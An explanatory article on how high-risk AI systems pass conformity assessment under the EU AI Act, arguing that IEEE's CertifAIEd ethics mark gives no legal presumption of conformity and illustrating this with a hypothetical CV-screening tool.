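A CertifAIEd mark does not count in AI Act conformity assessment. Article 43 of the Act determines which conformity assessment procedure a high-risk system must go through, and a private ethics certificate cannot satisfy any step in those procedures. A provider whose product carries the mark has the same legal duties as any other provider, though it may have more of the paperwork ready.

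### The routes in Article 43

For most Annex III uses, those in points 2 to 8, the provider carries out the assessment itself. These uses include recruitment, education and credit scoring. The procedure, called internal control, is set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's product requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. No outside party has to take part. A provider may ask a CertifAIEd assessor for an opinion, but it still has to reach its own conclusion and is responsible for it.

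The rule is stricter for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which are used for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition or sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or their substitute, common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. The notified body can ask for the training data, and it must test the system itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The only harmonised standard so far is on quality management, so a biometric provider would currently have to use a notified body.

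If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. In July 2026 the European Union added another exception for biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The Commission is usually responsible for assessing these systems and entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays.

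AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law. A surgical robot, for example, follows the medical device procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Under the July amendments to this part of Article 43, a product that falls under both Annex I and Annex III follows the product law, and a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law allows the manufacturer to skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, it may still do so, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system, and no such set of standards exists yet.

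### What does give a presumption of conformity

A provider can meet the Act's requirements by any technical means it can justify. A few specific things give the provider a presumption of conformity, which makes its choice easier to justify.

Harmonised standards under Article 40 are the main route to a presumption of conformity. If the standards bodies fail to deliver them, or deliver inadequate ones, the Commission can write common specifications under Article 41, which carry the same presumption. A provider that does not follow these specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

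Article 42 provides two narrower presumptions of conformity. A system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting where people will use it is presumed to meet the data governance requirement on that point. Under Article 42(2), a system certified through an EU cybersecurity scheme set up under Regulation (EU) 2019/881 is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

The cybersecurity clause is the best evidence of how the Act treats certificates. It identifies the EU law behind the scheme, requires a reference to the scheme in the Official Journal, and limits the certificate's effect to the part of the cybersecurity requirements it covers. The Act has no comparable clause for CertifAIEd. In 2026 the EU amended Article 42 so that systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products, can also count as meeting Article 15 on cybersecurity.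 It added nothing on ethics certification at that point, so the omission was not just an oversight in 2024.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* already called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but it gained special legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

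The standard tells providers in any sector how to set up, run and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It deals with the organisation more than the product, so a provider could follow it faithfully and still have to show by other means that its training data are suitable, its logs work and its system is accurate enough.

The presumption of conformity may not extend to Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the Act's high-risk chapter. Article 40(1) gives the presumption for the product requirements in Section 2, and the European Commission's request to the standards bodies likewise describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. But the 2026 amendment to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission asked for this standard and then cited it, so the practical risk looks small. A cautious provider would still keep its own evidence of compliance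 with Article 17.

The other standards are well behind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas where it requested standards, from data quality to conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), still only went to national members for comment in May 2026. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), were drafts in July.

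Even a document from CEN-CENELEC doesn't automatically count. *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* is a guide to the full set of standards, and its abstract states that it "will not lead to presumption of conformity".

### Why IEEE cannot write a harmonised standard

Under EU law, a standard can be harmonised only if CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, adopts it. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it. The standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. IEEE SA has not published a table of this kind for CertifAIEd.

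Like IEEE, CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, but an EU regulation gives their work a route into law that IEEE's work lacks. In a letter to campaigners, the European Commission (2025) described CEN and CENELEC as "private law bodies" and said it was not responsible for the content they produce.

IEEE material can enter by that route if experts who join the joint committee through their national standards bodies propose it, since they can propose text from any source. But acceptance elsewhere does not guarantee that the material will be accepted for the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, already existed when the European Commission asked for a new quality management standard, because the existing standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's. The CertifAIEd criteria would also have to match those goals and definitions, and they would start from a weaker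 position because they are not a formal IEEE standard.

### A CV-screening tool with the mark

Suppose a European company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software has passed the accountability and bias suites and carries the CertifAIEd mark. The company wants to bring a new version to market in early 2028, after the high-risk requirements begin to apply.

Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment. The Act lets some providers argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but that exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Ranking applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling, so the company has to use internal control.

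| Before the CE marking, the provider must | What it could reuse from the Case for Ethics |
|---|---|
| Run a quality management system (Article 17) | Organisational charts, policies, records of who is responsible for what |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | The Ethical Risk and Reward Profile, as a first list of possible harms |
| Show that its data are suitable and examine them for bias (Article 10) | Descriptions of the people affected and of known biases; probably little on the training data |
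| Write the technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV), including a plan for monitoring after sale | Architecture diagrams, the concept of operations, test reports |
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Existing records on logging, if the assessor asked for them |
| Write instructions for employers and design for human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Manuals, intervention protocols, thresholds at which a recruiter must step in |
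| Reach suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Any test results in the file, if they apply to the new version |
| Carry out the Annex VI check | Nothing, since the provider must make this judgement itself |
| Sign the EU declaration of conformity and register in the EU database (Articles 47 and 49) | Nothing beyond basic product details |

The Case for Ethics would save the most time on documentation. Its central claim, that the system is ethically sound, is of little use in the legal file. An inspector will want to know whether the system meets each requirement, so the company would do better to file the evidence under the relevant articles. If the model has been retrained, evidence about the earlier version also needs checking, because the new one can behave differently even if the company's organisational chart hasn't changed.

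Data governance would probably need the most new work, since the bias suite has little on training data. The company would have to show where its past hiring data came from, whether the data represent the applicants the tool will rank, and what it did about any gaps.

The company can then add the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the software online. The marking carries no notified body number because no notified body took part. Afterwards, the company must still monitor the system, report serious incidents and carry out a new conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

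### What would change the mark's standing

CertifAIEd would most obviously gain legal weight if a European standard adopted its criteria. Once the Commission cited that standard, any company that followed it would get the presumption of conformity, even without buying a CertifAIEd certificate. A certified company would still have to meet the European text, which might differ from IEEE's. The Commission could also draw on the criteria in a common specification, with much the same result.

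A firm that certifies products under CertifAIEd could also become a notified body. TÜV SÜD is a plausible candidate, since it already assesses medical devices under EU law. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the providers it assesses, to have enough competent staff, and to avoid activities that could compromise its judgement, particularly consultancy. The CertifAIEd assessor's coaching role could conflict with these rules. IEEE reduces the problem within its own programme by using a separate certifier, but Article 31 applies to the whole body, so a firm that had coached a provider through the Case for Ethics might have to turn down the same provider's conformity assessment under the Act.

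The European Union now lets a body seek designation under both a product law and the AI Act with a single application, where the product law provides for it. Existing notified bodies for Annex I products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the meantime, they can assess the AI in those products if authorities have already checked their independence and competence.

IEEE itself would find it harder to act as a notified body because it is an American organisation. Under Article 39, a body from outside the EU can do a notified body's work only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Article 31 requirements or an equivalent. A European subsidiary could apply under the ordinary rules instead.

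Designation as a notified body would still not make the mark count, because the body would be applying the Act's procedure and issuing a different certificate. It would also have no official role for the CV-screening tool, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that call for notified bodies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III. That would create much more work for certifiers, but they would do it under Annex VII rather than IEEE's criteria.

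### Voluntary codes and the rule on marks

CertifAIEd is better suited to systems that are not high-risk. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which providers of such systems apply some or all of the high-risk requirements or make other commitments, such as to sustainability and inclusive design. Companies and their associations can write these codes, with help from outside groups. A code could adopt IEEE's criteria, and IEEE's assessors could check whether companies followed it. Vienna's mail sorter would be a good candidate for such a code.

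Such a code gives no presumption of conformity, but its users wouldn't need one, since the high-risk requirements don't apply to their systems. If the company later sold the same software for a high-risk use, it would have to start the legal assessment from the beginning.

The mark can also appear on a high-risk product, within limits. Article 30 of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, which the AI Act applies to its own CE marking, makes the CE marking the only mark that attests conformity with the EU laws that require it. The article bans marks likely to mislead people about the meaning or form of the CE marking, and allows other marks if they don't make the CE marking harder to see or understand. The CertifAIEd logo with no added text should be acceptable. A provider that printed "certified to the EU AI Act" beside the logo would take a serious risk, and IEEE SA's phrase about "compliance with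 regulatory mandates" would be a poor choice for a product label.

### Is private certification useful before the official system is ready?

The best argument for private certification is that the Act relies on internal control, and for the CV-screening tool it requires no outside assessor. A CertifAIEd certifier has at least read the file and has no product to sell, so the mark offers some independence that the CE marking does not. The mark is also available now, while most of the harmonised standards are still drafts. A hospital or city council choosing software in 2026 may reasonably prefer an imperfect outside review to none.

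The testing company TÜV Austria offers a comparable scheme called TRUSTED AI. It grew out of an audit catalogue for machine-learning applications that the company published with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2021. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It seems closer to Articles 10 and 15 than CertifAIEd's suites are, because it addresses data and measured performance, but it has no more standing in conformity assessment.

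Both schemes risk giving buyers false assurance. The organisation seeking certification pays for the assessment, helps define its scope and supplies the evidence, and a buyer who sees only a logo can't tell which suites the assessor applied. Someone who takes the mark on a recruitment tool as proof that it treats job applicants fairly may ask fewer questions than someone who sees no mark. How useful certification is before 2027 therefore depends a good deal on whether buyers read the assessment report, which they could request in a tender.

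Official assessment can give false assurance too. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body for medical devices, certified the quality system of the French company PIP while PIP was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. An AI company could presumably deceive its assessor with false training records.

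Critics also object to how the official AI standards are made. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The European Commission's reply says the group is concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. The Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) opened an inquiry that September, questioned the Commission about its monitoring of the work, and asked to inspect documents.

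The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). But two days later she called for more openness in how the standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). IEEE is not very open either, since it publishes only the top level of its criteria. The complaint also does not change EN 18286's legal effect. A provider may rely on the harmonised standard until the Commission restricts or withdraws its citation, which the Commission can do after a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament.
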